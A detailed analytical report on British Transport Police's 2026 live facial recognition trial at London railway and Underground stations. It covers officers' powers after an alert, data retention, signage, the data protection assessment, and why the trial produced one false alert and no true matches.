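This does not help a woman who merely looks like someone on the list. BTP still wants the other person and has good reason to keep that person's image. The woman could trigger another alert at the next deployment, because BTP normally deletes the biometric data from an alert within 24 hours and the software has no record that officers cleared her.

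### What officers can and cannot do

British Transport Police policy makes clear that an alert alone does not justify an arrest, a search or detention. Officers can ask questions under their common law powers, but those powers do not oblige anyone to answer. The person can walk away unless the officer has some other power to detain them.

To arrest someone without a warrant, an officer must reasonably suspect them of an offence and have reasonable grounds to believe the arrest is necessary for one of the reasons in section 24 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. Refusing to give a name is not in itself an offence and does not automatically justify arrest. But one of those reasons is to find out a suspect's name when the officer cannot readily do so.

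The woman can lawfully refuse to identify herself, but her refusal may make an arrest easier to justify if the officer has compared the pictures, seen her face to face and reasonably suspects that she is the burglar. An innocent woman who shows a driving licence will probably be on her way sooner than one who stays silent.

BTP's list of offences includes failing to give a name and address under the railway byelaws. That duty applies to people whom staff or police reasonably suspect of breaking a byelaw, for example by travelling without a ticket, and an LFR alert does not create such a suspicion.

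The policy allows officers to act before they finish their checks if a person refuses to cooperate and the officer "genuinely believes" that immediate action is necessary. The officer should then finish the checks as soon as possible. A genuine belief is a lower standard than the reasonable grounds the Act requires for an arrest without a warrant. The Act takes precedence, so an officer who sincerely but unreasonably trusted an alert would have no lawful basis for such an arrest.

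### How far people correct the machine

Officers who review alerts can catch false matches, but not people the system missed. Comparing the camera image with the watchlist photo also won't show them that a warrant has expired or that police have already dealt with the person. British Transport Police relies on up-to-date watchlists and checks of police records to avoid acting on outdated information.

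Some of the best evidence from real deployments comes from the Met's early trials. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of them for a 2019 report, *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. Of the 42 alerts they analysed, officers dismissed 16 as not credible and decided to act on 26. Officers lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. The system had correctly identified eight of the people stopped and misidentified the other 14.

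If all 16 dismissals were correct, officers caught 16 of 30 known false alerts, just over half. Review helped, but nearly two-thirds of the people officers stopped had been misidentified. The software has improved since then, and BTP's officers should have far fewer false alerts to judge, so these figures are a poor guide to how many people BTP will wrongly stop. They do show that officers can approve many false matches when the software produces them.

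In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), David White and colleagues asked passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers wrongly accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed somebody else. They were no better than students at matching faces, and officers with more experience were no more accurate, although some individuals did very well.

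White and other colleagues then studied staff who use facial recognition software to check passport applications (*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, 2015). Ordinary passport staff again did no better than students at finding the right face among the software's suggestions, while specialist facial examiners scored 20 percentage points higher. The task was harder than BTP's, since the staff had to search a set of similar faces instead of judging one pair. But both studies suggest that choosing talented people and training them thoroughly matters more than practice alone.

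British Transport Police operators must complete the software supplier's course and be signed off as competent before they use the live system. The force's policy does not require a test of how well they match faces. Reviewers vary so much in this skill that adding a test would be an inexpensive improvement.

A second reviewer should help too, but less than if the two reviewers judged independently. If each accepted 14 per cent of false matches, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only about 2 per cent (0.14 × 0.14). BTP's reviewers are not independent, because the engagement officer knows that the software has reported a match and may know that the operator agrees. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, a 2020 study by John Howard and colleagues, found that telling people about an earlier decision on a pair of faces shifted their own judgement towards it. The software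 also picks out the pairs that look most alike, so its false alerts are likely to be harder to judge than random pairs of strangers.

Operators can also dismiss a correct alert. BTP records an alert as false if the operator decides from the images that the two faces differ, without anyone speaking to the person. If the operator is wrong, a wanted person is not stopped and the error is attributed to the software. BTP's figures for confirmed alerts, where officers have spoken to the person, are therefore more reliable than its figures for alerts that operators judged only from the images.

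The identity check is a much stronger safeguard than comparing photographs. Officers do it only after stopping the person, so it can prevent a wrongful arrest but not the stop itself. In 2024, for example, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, one of the claimants in the case against the Met, after a false match.

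## What happens to other passengers' data, and can they avoid the scan?

Almost no one who walks past the mast is on a watchlist. Suppose a woman with no police record crosses the zone of recognition at Victoria on 11 August. The software finds no match and deletes her template at once, but British Transport Police (BTP) can keep the camera's video of her until 11 September. The table shows the retention periods in BTP's policy.

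| Data | How long BTP keeps it | Reasons to keep it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Template that produces no alert | The software deletes it at once | None |
| Biometric data from an alert | Up to 24 hours after the deployment | Evidence, police records rules, complaints |
| Watchlist | Up to 24 hours after the deployment | None given |
| Video from the mast | Up to 31 days | Evidence, police records rules, complaints, approved testing |

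### Templates and footage

Transport for London (TfL) told passengers that "anyone not on the watchlist will have their image automatically and immediately deleted". That is true of the biometric template, but TfL did not mention the video, which is kept for 31 days. British Transport Police (BTP) discloses this on its web page, but not in its answers to common questions. TfL's statement is also wrong about anyone who triggers a false alert, because BTP may keep the pictures and biometric data from the alert until the next day.

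The system deletes the biometric data of people who cause no alert, but British Transport Police (BTP) could recreate it for as long as it holds the video, because software can compute a new template from footage. Anyone can also look at the footage, whereas a template works only with the algorithm that made it. BTP nevertheless argues in its data protection assessment that the deletion means "any potential alternative use of this information is not possible". The retention rules don't prohibit a detective investigating a robbery at Victoria from taking a still from the mast's footage and searching it against custody images, as BTP already does with other CCTV.

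The extra footage makes a modest difference, because stations are already full of cameras and BTP plans to put the mast in view of existing CCTV. But BTP positions the mast's cameras to capture detailed, front-on views of faces, so their footage is probably better suited to a later search than footage from a ceiling camera.

BTP can also keep footage beyond 31 days to test the software, but it would first need a separate data protection assessment for the tests and a way to inform the people in the footage. Informing them would be difficult when BTP doesn't know who they are.

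Anya Proops KC, for the Met, argued in court that the intrusion on privacy was "only minimal" because the system deletes data from non-matches within a fraction of a second, City AM reported. This is a reasonable point about templates, but it does not cover video that a force keeps for a month.

### What remains after a false alert

BTP keeps more data on a traveller whom the software wrongly flags. Commanders can use the pictures to review the deployment, and BTP records the person's apparent age range, sex and race, but not their name, in its register of deployments. If the person complains, BTP can keep the data for the investigation.

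British Transport Police (BTP) has given two different periods for keeping data from alerts. Its policy sets a limit of 24 hours, but BTP told an advisory group in November 2025 that it keeps matches for 28 days, according to the equality assessment it signed in August. The trial had not yet begun when BTP gave that answer, so the 28 days may come from an earlier plan, but the figure was not corrected in two later revisions of the assessment.

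The shorter period protects privacy but makes it harder to find out what happened. People have a right to ask for a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, but British Transport Police (BTP) recognises that it may have deleted the data before a request arrives. It therefore briefs officers to extract and save the data if somebody asks at the scene. Someone who writes two days later may get only the video, and only if BTP can find them in it.

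### How passengers find out

BTP says it announces each deployment on its website and social media. In June, the web page listed the Euston deployment with a date but no hours. BTP and TfL announced the Victoria deployment on 10 August, the day before it happened. A commuter who wanted to avoid the cameras would therefore need to check the website every day, which few people are likely to do.

Most passengers will depend on signs to learn about the scan. British Transport Police uses the national police design on A1 posters (about 84 centimetres tall), with large, high-contrast lettering and QR codes linking to more information. Officers can also answer questions and give out leaflets. Under the force's policy, the signs go immediately before the operational area. If a sign is ten metres from the zone of recognition, a person walking at an ordinary pace has about seven seconds to notice it,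 read it and change direction. That is too little time to scan a QR code and read a policy, so the codes mainly help people who stop or have already walked through.

All the signs are in English. BTP accepts that some people won't understand them, but argues that posters in several languages would take up too much room and could cause congestion. It suggests that people use the translation function on their phones, but concedes that not everyone will have the means or know to do so. At St Pancras it would keep the cameras away from international arrivals and departures, but that doesn't help people who can't read English and arrive at Victoria on trains from Gatwick Airport.

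Loudspeaker announcements could reach people who miss the signs. BTP does not control the loudspeakers, so it needs the station operator's agreement to use them. It also worries that passengers would think the cameras covered the whole station, though naming the entrance or passage where the cameras are would largely remove that worry. On the Underground the operator is TfL, which could make such announcements itself.

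There is little evidence of how well these measures worked underground. For the first deployment, BTP marked the alternative routes on a map of Victoria Tube station, which TechRadar reprinted. TfL promised that the cameras would operate in "signed areas" so that customers could make informed choices. No independent account of where the signs stood, or of any announcements, has appeared as of 5 December 2026.

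British Transport Police has promised to count scans of the QR codes and to sort the feedback from each deployment into positive, neutral and negative. These figures will come mostly from people who noticed the signs. To learn how many missed them, BTP would have to ask a sample of passengers leaving the zone whether they knew a camera had just scanned their faces.

### Is taking part voluntary?

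British Transport Police (BTP) says in its answers to common questions that participation "is voluntary" because people can choose another route. But its document on the legal basis for handling sensitive data says people cannot freely give consent to the police, because the police have so much more power than they do. The same document says no part of live facial recognition relies on consent or seeks it, and the data protection assessment calls consent "impractical". BTP relies instead on the scan being strictly necessary for policing.

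These statements are compatible only if "voluntary" means that a person is free to go another way. The word usually means that someone knows what is happening and agrees to it, but the software also scans passengers who walk past a sign without seeing it. "Avoidable" would be more accurate, although whether a passenger can avoid the scan depends on her route.

In the data protection assessment, British Transport Police (BTP) promises a signposted alternative route "without any detriment or inconvenience". In the August equality assessment, BTP promises only that the route won't be an "unreasonable diversion" or disadvantage people with mobility needs, and acknowledges the "inherent difficulty in providing a meaningful route of non-consent". The weaker promise is more realistic, since almost any detour in a busy station takes some time.

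The route around the cameras also works against the purpose of the deployment, because the software can check fewer faces as more passengers learn about the route and use it. As TechRadar pointed out, criminals can presumably take it too. The cameras work best when people pass through a narrow space, and British Transport Police advises officers to look for opportunities to "funnel or restrict" movement within the zone.

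### Who can use the other route

A commuter on a wide concourse may be able to walk round the zone, which is only a few people wide. In a narrow Tube passage, the zone could stretch from wall to wall, and she would need a different passage or entrance. If she first sees the sign at the top of an escalator, she can't safely turn back with a crowd behind her, so the sign would have to be at the bottom.

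BTP has committed not to place a zone where it would restrict access to trains or exits. The camera usually films an area larger than the zone, so a commuter who takes the signed route around it could still appear in the video.

A wheelchair user needs an alternative route without stairs. Before a deployment, British Transport Police (BTP) sends its LFR team and the Bronze Commander to walk the route, discuss lifts and resting places with station staff, and record the agreed route on video. At London Bridge, Network Rail advised BTP that a detour of more than 50 metres requires rest stops. The commuter can walk 50 metres in about 36 seconds, but that distance may make the route unusable for someone who can manage only short distances.

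These precautions are sensible, but they limit where BTP can put the cameras. If a Tube station has only one lift to the platforms, a zone across the approach to that lift would leave a wheelchair user no way round, and BTP could not keep its promise there. The videos would show how well BTP has chosen its routes, but the force has committed only to keeping them for reference.

Blind passengers have the weakest protection. BTP lists the danger that they won't know about the scan under the heading "Unable to mitigate/residual risk". It keeps an officer near the mast to help anyone in difficulty, but the software may scan a blind passenger before she meets that officer. The website could help someone who plans ahead, although BTP says it only partly meets the accessibility standard. BTP also argues that station-wide announcements might put visually impaired people off using the station. That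 is possible, but without an announcement they can't decide for themselves whether to use it.

BTP keeps under-13s off its watchlists, but the software still has to compute a template of a six-year-old's face before it can find that there is no match. In its equality assessment, BTP discusses age almost entirely in relation to children who might be on the watchlist and the accuracy of their photographs. It does not explain how a young child passing through, who has to go where the accompanying adult goes, could make a choice about the scan.

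Station staff have even less choice than passengers if their work takes them through the zone. Trade unions raised this at a meeting on 4 June. British Transport Police replied that, where reasonable and practical, it would keep zones away from ticket barriers and other places where staff spend a lot of time. It could not rule out that some staff would have to pass through a zone to complete security checks.

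A passenger who sees the sign and turns back has broken no rule. British Transport Police requires the commander to brief officers that they have no power to make anyone cooperate in having their face captured. An officer might ask the passenger to take off their sunglasses, but the passenger can refuse. The briefing requirement does not settle whether officers may treat turning back as suspicious. Either way, officers can speak to the passenger, and the passenger can walk on.

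### The data protection assessment

British Transport Police (BTP) set out these risks in a data protection impact assessment, which an organisation should complete before it starts handling personal data in a way that could seriously affect people. The project team gave BTP's information management staff the full assessment on 10 February 2026, the day before the cameras went live at London Bridge. The assessment gives December 2025 as the intended start date for scanning.

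The team scored each risk by adding a number from one to three for its likelihood to another for its severity. A total of five or six is high, four is medium and anything less is low. Before safeguards, 18 of the 22 risks were high and four were medium. The high risks included:

- interfering excessively with passengers' privacy
- using the system for a purpose the public would not expect
- collecting more data than the deployment needs
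- keeping data too long or failing to protect it
- failing to inform people that the system is processing their data

After safeguards, BTP rated none of the risks high, 19 medium and three low. BTP said it had lowered all 18 of the high risks because the safeguards had made them less likely. Each had started with two points for "possible" and three for "severe", so BTP had to reclassify the likelihood as "remote" to bring the total down to four.

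That rating is hard to defend for the risk that people won't be informed. BTP relied mainly on signs and advance publicity to reduce this risk, but it accepted in the later equality assessment that blind people and people who do not read English could enter the zone without knowing. At a busy London station, some of them almost certainly will. Rating the likelihood as "possible" instead of "remote" would return this risk to high.

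The published assessment also leaves blank the front-page boxes for the outcome, the approver's name and the date. On the last page, however, the deputy data protection officer advised on 10 February that BTP had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The officer gave this advice before the first deployment, on the same day the team submitted the assessment, but may have seen earlier drafts.

The blank boxes still matter because each stands for a different outcome. One is for risks that BTP has reduced to acceptable levels, which the data protection officer signs off. Another is for "medium to high risks remaining", which the force's senior officer for information risk must accept. The deputy's advice fits the first, but 19 medium risks remained, which seems to fit the second. The published version does not show which one BTP chose or who took responsibility for the remaining risks.

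The deputy officer also called for continuing review during the trial. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had earlier advised police to update their assessments for each deployment, according to ITPro's *ICO neuters UK police use of facial recognition technology*. BTP's written authorisation for each deployment may partly serve the same purpose.

When TfL announced the Underground trial on 10 August, it linked to the first stage of the data protection assessment, a preliminary British Transport Police (BTP) form from February. No later signed version has surfaced, nor has one written for the Underground. BTP revised its separate equality assessment in June and again in July after talks with TfL, and a chief superintendent signed it on 6 August. Other forces have published signed data protection assessments. *Alliance Data Protection Impact Assessment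 (DPIA) Live Facial Recognition* (Galasso, 2026), prepared for Devon and Cornwall Police and Dorset Police, shows the data protection officer's sign-off date, 1 June 2026, on its cover.

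## What has the trial found, and what explains the result?

Between February and July 2026, British Transport Police (BTP) scanned more than 500,000 faces at mainline stations in London. The software raised one alert, which was false, so it correctly recognised no one on a watchlist.

On 24 June, Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) repeated figures from the newspaper Metro: over 330,000 faces scanned, no correct alerts and one false alert. In August, BTP told Jaffer that "no alerts have resulted in a confirmed match". The Guardian published fuller figures at the end of September, which McKay's *Six-Month Trial of Live Facial Recognition in London Railway Stations* (2026) summarised: 18 deployments, more than half a million faces scanned and one alert, which picked out the wrong person. This must be the false alert Metro reported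 in June, so BTP scanned roughly another 170,000 faces after that report without an alert.

None of these figures measures how LFR performs on the Underground. The Guardian's count ends in July, before the Victoria deployment. BTP's August statement may cover that deployment, because Jaffer published it a week later, but it gives no separate result for Victoria. As of 5 December 2026, no results have appeared for the Underground or for the mainline deployments since July.

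### What the trial cost

McKay put the cost of the 18 deployments at about £321,000, or nearly £18,000 each. No breakdown has been published, but if the figure includes the mast, cameras and software, which BTP can reuse, further deployments should cost less.

McKay also reported that the deployments took nearly 100 hours of officers' time, or about five and a half hours each. The Metropolitan Police (the Met) runs its cameras at one place for roughly that long, so the figure is probably the time BTP's cameras were on, not the working time of everyone involved. Each deployment needs at least an operator, officers to speak to people and a Bronze Commander. If six people worked at each one, the total would be nearer 600 hours, not counting time spent compiling the watchlists.

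It is hard to say whether this is expensive by police standards, because the Met's costs are also unclear. Garbett (2026) argued in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that the Met can't prove LFR does more for public safety than other policing would unless it sets out what its deployments cost. Garbett, a London Assembly member, wants the Met to stop using LFR altogether, but the point about costs holds regardless. One would also need to know what the same officers could have achieved without the cameras.

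### The 13 arrests

BTP told Jaffer that by mid-August its officers had made 13 arrests while the cameras were running, for offences including theft, public order offences and breaches of criminal behaviour orders, which are court orders that restrict what an offender may do. Officers also arrested four people wanted by other forces. It is unclear from BTP's statement whether those four are among the 13.

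None of the arrests came directly from an alert, and BTP leaves them out of its LFR results. In its September reply to the Guardian, BTP called them "associated arrests", as McKay reported, and added assault and possession of an offensive weapon to the list of offences. It also said officers had located people wanted by the courts.

Officers made 13 arrests in about 18 deployments, which is fewer than one per deployment. Officers who spend five hours on a busy concourse will probably arrest somebody eventually, even without LFR, and BTP has not said how many arrests the same officers would normally make on patrol. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether combining patrols with LFR helped.

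However, the arrests raise a question about the watchlists, because BTP's rules allow it to list people wanted by the courts and, subject to conditions, people under criminal behaviour orders. If officers found such people at the stations but the software did not, they may not have been on the day's list, they may not have walked through the zone of recognition, or the software may have missed them. Each would be a different fault. BTP could have checked by comparing the names of those arrested with the watchlist before deleting it, but it has not said whether it did.

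The four people wanted by other forces are easier to explain, because British Transport Police (BTP) limits the pilot's watchlists to people of interest to BTP. A man wanted only by Kent Police could therefore walk past the camera without triggering an alert. These arrests are good evidence that wanted people use the stations, including some BTP was not looking for.

### The Met's results

The Met has used LFR far more, mostly on streets. The natural comparison is with its figures for the year to September 2025, which come from the same Metropolitan Police report as the 962 arrests. A second comparison is the Met's six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, where it fixed cameras to lampposts and other street structures. Staff watched the alerts remotely, with officers nearby. Over 470,000 people passed the cameras, and the pilot led to 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to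 expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

| | BTP, February to July 2026 | Met, year to September 2025 | Met's Croydon pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 18 | 203 | Six-month pilot |
| Faces | Over 500,000 | 3,147,436 | Over 470,000 |
| Alerts | 1 | 2,077 | Not given |
| False alerts | 1 | 10 | Not given |
| Arrests from LFR | 0 | 962 | 173 |
| Faces per arrest | No arrests | About 3,270 | About 2,720 |

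BTP scanned more faces than the Met did in Croydon and made no arrests from alerts. At the Met's overall arrest rate, scanning half a million faces would have led to about 150 arrests.

Some of the 962 people the Met arrested using LFR would have been arrested anyway, when officers called at their homes or stopped them for something else. LFR led to their arrest sooner, which can still matter a great deal if the person is dangerous. The Met's total therefore overstates how many arrests depended on LFR. BTP has a more basic problem, since its software found nobody to arrest.

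A true alert often doesn't lead to an arrest. Fewer than half of the Met's true alerts did, partly because police also list people who are only subject to conditions and may be obeying them. BTP had no true alerts for anyone on its lists, including people it only wanted to check, so its result is worse than "no arrests" suggests.

### Did crime fall?

BTP told Jaffer that crime had fallen during the operations, but gave no numbers and named no stations. It credited the fall to "broader policing activity and increased officer presence", not to facial recognition. That explanation is more plausible, since LFR had not led officers to any offenders.

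In Croydon, the Met reported a 10.5 per cent fall in crime. LFR could have contributed more directly here, because the pilot led to 173 arrests and anyone imprisoned as a result could not offend in the town centre. One of those arrested, a registered sex offender, went to prison for two years. The cameras may also have deterred people from offending. But the 10.5 per cent is a before-and-after figure, so it cannot separate the effect of the cameras from everything else that changed.

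LFR's effect on crime is hard to measure, partly because police tend to use it where crime is already high. BTP says that it uses crime data to pick stations. If a station has an unusually bad spring, its figures will probably improve in the summer even if nobody does anything, because unusually high figures seldom last. Seasons, changes in passenger numbers and police operations elsewhere also affect the count. Offenders may also move to the next station, in which case crime falls at one station but not across the network.

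A control area helps with most of these problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that offences at a station with LFR fall from 100 to 90 a month, while offences at a similar station without it fall from 100 to 93. The estimated effect of the operation is the difference between the two changes:

(90 − 100) − (93 − 100) = −3

The 10 per cent fall at the first station shrinks to a 3 per cent effect. Even that may be chance, because a monthly count near 100 commonly varies by about 10 either way. If the first station also had more officers than the second, the calculation would measure the combined effect of officers and cameras. To isolate the effect of the cameras, BTP would need a third station with the extra officers but no LFR.

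The Croydon figure is weak evidence for LFR, since one would expect crime to fall if the cameras worked. It also makes it unlikely that the cameras caused a large increase in recorded crime. But it can't show how much of the fall, if any, LFR caused. British Transport Police commits in its policy to monitoring robbery, sexual offences and violence against women and girls in the areas where it uses LFR, but doesn't mention comparing those areas with other stations. If the final evaluation follows that plan, it will have the same weakness.

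### How many alerts should BTP have expected?

The number of alerts depends on how many of the half a million faces scanned belonged to people on the list. The Met's results allow a rough estimate of what BTP should have found.

In the year to September 2025 the Met had 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false. That leaves 2,067 true ones, or about one for every 1,520 faces. At that rate, BTP's 500,000 faces would have produced about 330 true alerts.

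This is not a fair comparison, because the Met looks for many more people. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists about 16,840 people on each of its watchlists in early January. If BTP's lists held 1,000, and a person on either list was equally likely to pass, BTP should have expected about a seventeenth as many alerts:

500,000 ÷ 1,520 × 1,000 ÷ 16,800 ≈ 20

BTP's policy commits it to publishing the length of each watchlist, but neither McKay nor Jaffer gives any lengths, and none have turned up elsewhere. The figure of 1,000 is therefore only an illustration. The table also uses 300 and 3,000 because the policy says a list typically holds several hundred to a few thousand entries.

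The number of faces may be misleading, too. BTP scanned about 28,000 faces per deployment and the Met about 15,500, but the software can count one traveller many times, perhaps more often in a slow station crowd than on a street. The last column avoids this problem by applying the Met's rate of about 10 true alerts per deployment to BTP's 18 deployments.

| People on BTP's list | True alerts expected, based on faces | True alerts expected, based on deployments |
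|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 11 |
| 3,000 | 59 | 33 |

Both methods assume that the Met's lists were about as long in the year to September 2025 as in January 2026, that the software recognises people equally well in both settings, and that a person on BTP's list is as likely to walk past the cameras as a person on the Met's.

If true alerts happen independently and the expected number is λ, the chance of the trial's result of zero is e^(−λ). That is about 1 in 60,000 with 11 expected, 0.2 per cent with six and 5 per cent with three. Real alerts may be less independent, because one wanted commuter can pass every morning while another never comes, and that makes zero somewhat more likely. Still, a satisfactory explanation has to show why the expected number was about three or fewer.

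### Was the watchlist too short?

If everything else matched the Met, the expected number would fall to three only if BTP's lists held no more than about 150 people, based on the number of faces, or about 275, based on the number of deployments. The policy's "several hundred" is only a little above that, so lists at the bottom of BTP's range could almost explain the result by themselves, but lists of 1,000 or more could not.

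Other forces have found people with fairly short watchlists. At one deployment recorded in Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026), a list of 2,823 people produced six true alerts from 17,331 faces, and officers arrested three people. Scaling down from the Met's results would have predicted about two alerts. At Pendleton Precinct, a list of 2,734 people produced no true alerts, but the cameras scanned only 1,824 faces, so even a good list would probably have produced none.

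Six alerts from a single deployment could be luck. They might also mean that a short list works better than its length suggests if officers choose people with a real connection to the place. In that case, who BTP leaves off the list matters more than how many people it leaves off. The pilot's lists exclude people wanted only by other forces, although by August officers had arrested four such people during deployments. Adding this group would lengthen the lists and might well produce alerts, but it would also widen the trial beyond what BTP told the public.

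The false alert is the only evidence that the lists were not very short, and it is weak. The Met had about one false alert per 315,000 faces. If false alerts rise in proportion to the length of the list, BTP should have expected about 0.1 false alerts from half a million faces with a list of 1,000, and about 0.01 with a list of 150. One false alert would therefore be unlikely with either list, but much more so with the shorter one. But it is a single event, and a poor custody photograph or bad camera angle could account for it.

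This explanation is easy to check because BTP's register of deployments should record the length of every watchlist. If the lengths are in the low hundreds, they would explain much of the result.

### Did people on the list pass the cameras?

The system can identify people on the watchlist only if they pass the cameras during a deployment, which lasts just a few hours. BTP's rules let it list people who may rarely use the station.

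The Met made 203 deployments with lists of about 16,800 people, using software that recognises roughly 79 per cent of listed people who pass. Its 2,067 true alerts imply that each listed person had about a 1 in 1,300 chance of passing the camera during any one deployment. For BTP to expect no more than three alerts from a list of 1,000, that chance would have to be below about 1 in 4,700, so people on its list would need to be between three and four times less likely to pass the camera than people on the Met's.

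More faces pass through a terminus than along a high street, but a smaller share of them may belong to people the police want to find. A high street serves people who live nearby and come back often, and the Met can choose one in an area where many people on its watchlist live. A terminus draws passengers from a much wider area, and many of them have never had anything to do with the police.

Manchester allows a rare comparison between a transport hub and streets, because the same police force used watchlists of similar length in both. Across five city-centre deployments in December 2025 and January 2026, Greater Manchester Police's cameras scanned 114,484 faces and produced 55 true alerts, or one per 2,080 faces. At Manchester Airport on 14 January, with 9,169 people on the watchlist, they scanned 12,113 faces and produced two true alerts, according to the August version of the force's register.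 That is one per 6,060 faces, about a third of the city-centre rate. The airport deployment the next day produced no true alerts.

Two alerts are little evidence, and results from an airport may not apply to a railway station. Wanted people may avoid airports because passengers have to show a passport or other ID to fly, whereas anyone can enter Euston without identification.

*Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025 (accessible)* (2026), a government record of deployments at Holyhead, the ferry port in north Wales, provides little evidence for either side. Three of its entries cover 3,571 faces, with lists of 1,942 and 4,867 people and a threshold of 0.64, and produced one correct alert. The Met's rate, scaled to those lists, predicts about half an alert, so Holyhead did at least as well as expected. The result does show that a transport site can produce a correct alert with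 a list of a few thousand people, even when few people pass.

If London stations yield a third as many true alerts as the Met's streets, as the first day at Manchester Airport would suggest, BTP should have expected one or two alerts with a list of 300 and between four and seven with a list of 1,000. Zero alerts would be unremarkable in the first case and surprising but possible in the second. Short lists and few listed travellers can together explain the result much more easily than either can alone.

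If that is the explanation, moving the trial underground may not help. Tube stations have more local traffic than a terminus, and a station near the homes of several wanted people might do better. But Victoria, where BTP began the Underground trial, is a major interchange much like the mainline stations it had already tried.

### Did the software miss them?

The software may have failed to recognise wanted people who passed the cameras. BTP acknowledges in its policy that crowding can cause the software to miss more true matches, and its stations were busy. If the cameras ran for the full 100 hours McKay reported, BTP's system processed about 83 faces a minute. The Metropolitan Police's system processed about 46 a minute in the force's first four recorded deployments of 2026.

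Crowding of that kind lowers recognition, but probably not enough to explain the result. In Mansfield's test, crowds of more than 70 people a minute lowered the true recognition rate by only about six percentage points. For a list of 1,000 to produce only three expected alerts, recognition at BTP's threshold would have to fall from about 79 per cent to between 12 and 22 per cent. A badly placed camera or wrong settings could cause that at one station, but it would be remarkable for such a failure to last through 18 deployments without anyone noticing.

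BTP's tests with staff volunteers could rule out a general breakdown in recognition, though they could miss a loss of accuracy at rush hour. If the recognition rate were only 20 per cent, 20 passes would produce about four alerts instead of 16, and the operator would see at once that something was wrong.

Under the policy, staff should record and report the true recognition rate, but the rate is not on the policy's list of results to publish, which includes the threshold, the alerts and the number of faces. No figure has become public. The trial produced no true alerts, so this rate is arguably the most important number to publish, because it would show whether the cameras could have found a wanted person who walked past.

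Old or poor custody images may also have caused BTP to miss some matches. The Met still gets alerts using such images, so this could explain the gap only if BTP's images were much worse.

### What did BTP mean by a "deliberately high threshold"?

In August BTP gave Jaffer a partial explanation, saying it had set "a deliberately high threshold to prioritise accuracy and reduce the likelihood of misidentification". Jaffer's article paraphrased this differently, saying BTP had set the threshold high in terms of the offenders it was trying to find, which would mean the threshold was the seriousness of the offence.

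BTP's own words fit the similarity score much better than the restricted watchlist. Requiring a higher score reduces misidentification, while limiting the list to serious offenders doesn't make the software better at telling faces apart. In its data protection assessment, BTP also describes a score of 0.64 as above the recommended threshold.

BTP's threshold of 0.64 is high by earlier standards, but the Met has since raised its own to match. In 2024 the Met's default was 0.60 and South Wales Police usually used 0.62, according to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. The Metropolitan Police record for January 2026 gives a minimum of 0.64. At the first four deployments that month, the Met's cameras scanned 60,990 faces and raised 33 alerts, all of which the force recorded as true. Officers made 15 arrests. Twelve of the alerts and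 seven of the arrests came from a six-hour deployment on Ilford High Street.

LFR can therefore still find people at a threshold of 0.64. Even if the Met used 0.60 throughout the year to September 2025, Mansfield's recognition rates imply that, with a list of 1,000, the higher threshold would reduce the expected number of alerts only from 20 to between 17 and 18.

If BTP did mean the seriousness of offences, the length of the watchlist could explain much of the result. A list limited to people suspected of robbery, knife crime or sexual assault would be shorter than BTP's rules allow, since those rules also cover graffiti and bicycle theft. Limiting the list in this way would be defensible, but it would also mean that BTP had searched half a million faces for rather few people, which makes the intrusion on everyone else harder to justify.

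### Did publicity keep wanted people away?

People who know that police want them have good reason to heed BTP's announcements and signs, and they can take the route that avoids the cameras. But the Met also uses signs and still gets alerts. Its six-month pilot in Croydon led to 173 arrests, even though the cameras were fixed to lampposts and other structures and local people had time to learn where they were. Publicity explains the difference only if it works much better at stations. With a list of 1,000, about three-quarters or more of the wanted people would have had to avoid the zone to bring the expected number of alerts down to three. That seems unlikely, because BTP announced the Victoria deployment only the day before and most people approaching a mast have little time to react. Some probably did avoid it, but a single alert is too little evidence to estimate how many.

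Avoidance could also be a kind of success. Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner for England and Wales, told the Guardian, in comments McKay reported, that a shop using facial recognition to keep particular people out succeeds if they stay away, while police trying to catch people succeed when they catch them. By that measure, Sampson said, the trial "doesn't appear to have been very fruitful". He added that everything depends on the watchlists.

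Sampson now works for Facewatch, which supplies facial recognition to shops, so he has an interest in showing that the technology works better there. But his standard is the right one for this trial, because BTP's stated purpose is to find wanted people. BTP responded to the Guardian by citing arrests officers had made during deployments, but those arrests don't show whether the trial met that standard.

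The absence of alerts is not enough evidence that the cameras kept wanted people away and made the stations safer, and BTP hasn't claimed that they did. If it were enough, both finding offenders and failing to find them would count in favour of the cameras. Any deterrent effect may also have been brief, because a deployment lasts about half a working day. A man who avoided Euston because of the cameras on 11 June could have gone back the next morning.

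## How often is the system wrong, and about whom?

The trial produced only one alert from more than 500,000 faces, and it was false. The error rate was therefore about 0.0002 per cent of faces, but 100 per cent of alerts. Police forces tend to publish the rate per face, which makes the system look almost perfect, while campaigners tend to quote the share of alerts that were wrong, which makes it look useless.

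### Errors per face and errors per alert

Suppose 100,000 people who are not on the watchlist walk past a camera. The software wrongly flags one in 20,000 of them, and it recognises 79 per cent of the people who are on the list, as NeoFace did at a threshold of 0.64 in Mansfield's test. Only the number of wanted people changes from row to row in this invented example.

| Wanted people who pass | True alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that are wrong |
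|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.005% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.005% | 86% |
| 10 | 7.9 | 5 | 0.005% | 39% |
| 100 | 79 | 5 | 0.005% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 790 | 5 | 0.005% | 0.6% |

The software performs equally well in every row, but an officer should trust an alert far more when a larger share of passers-by are wanted. If the software recognises a fraction t of wanted people and wrongly flags a fraction f of everyone else, half its alerts will be wrong when there is one wanted person for every t ÷ f others. Here t is 0.79 and f is 1 in 20,000, which gives one wanted person for every 15,800 others.

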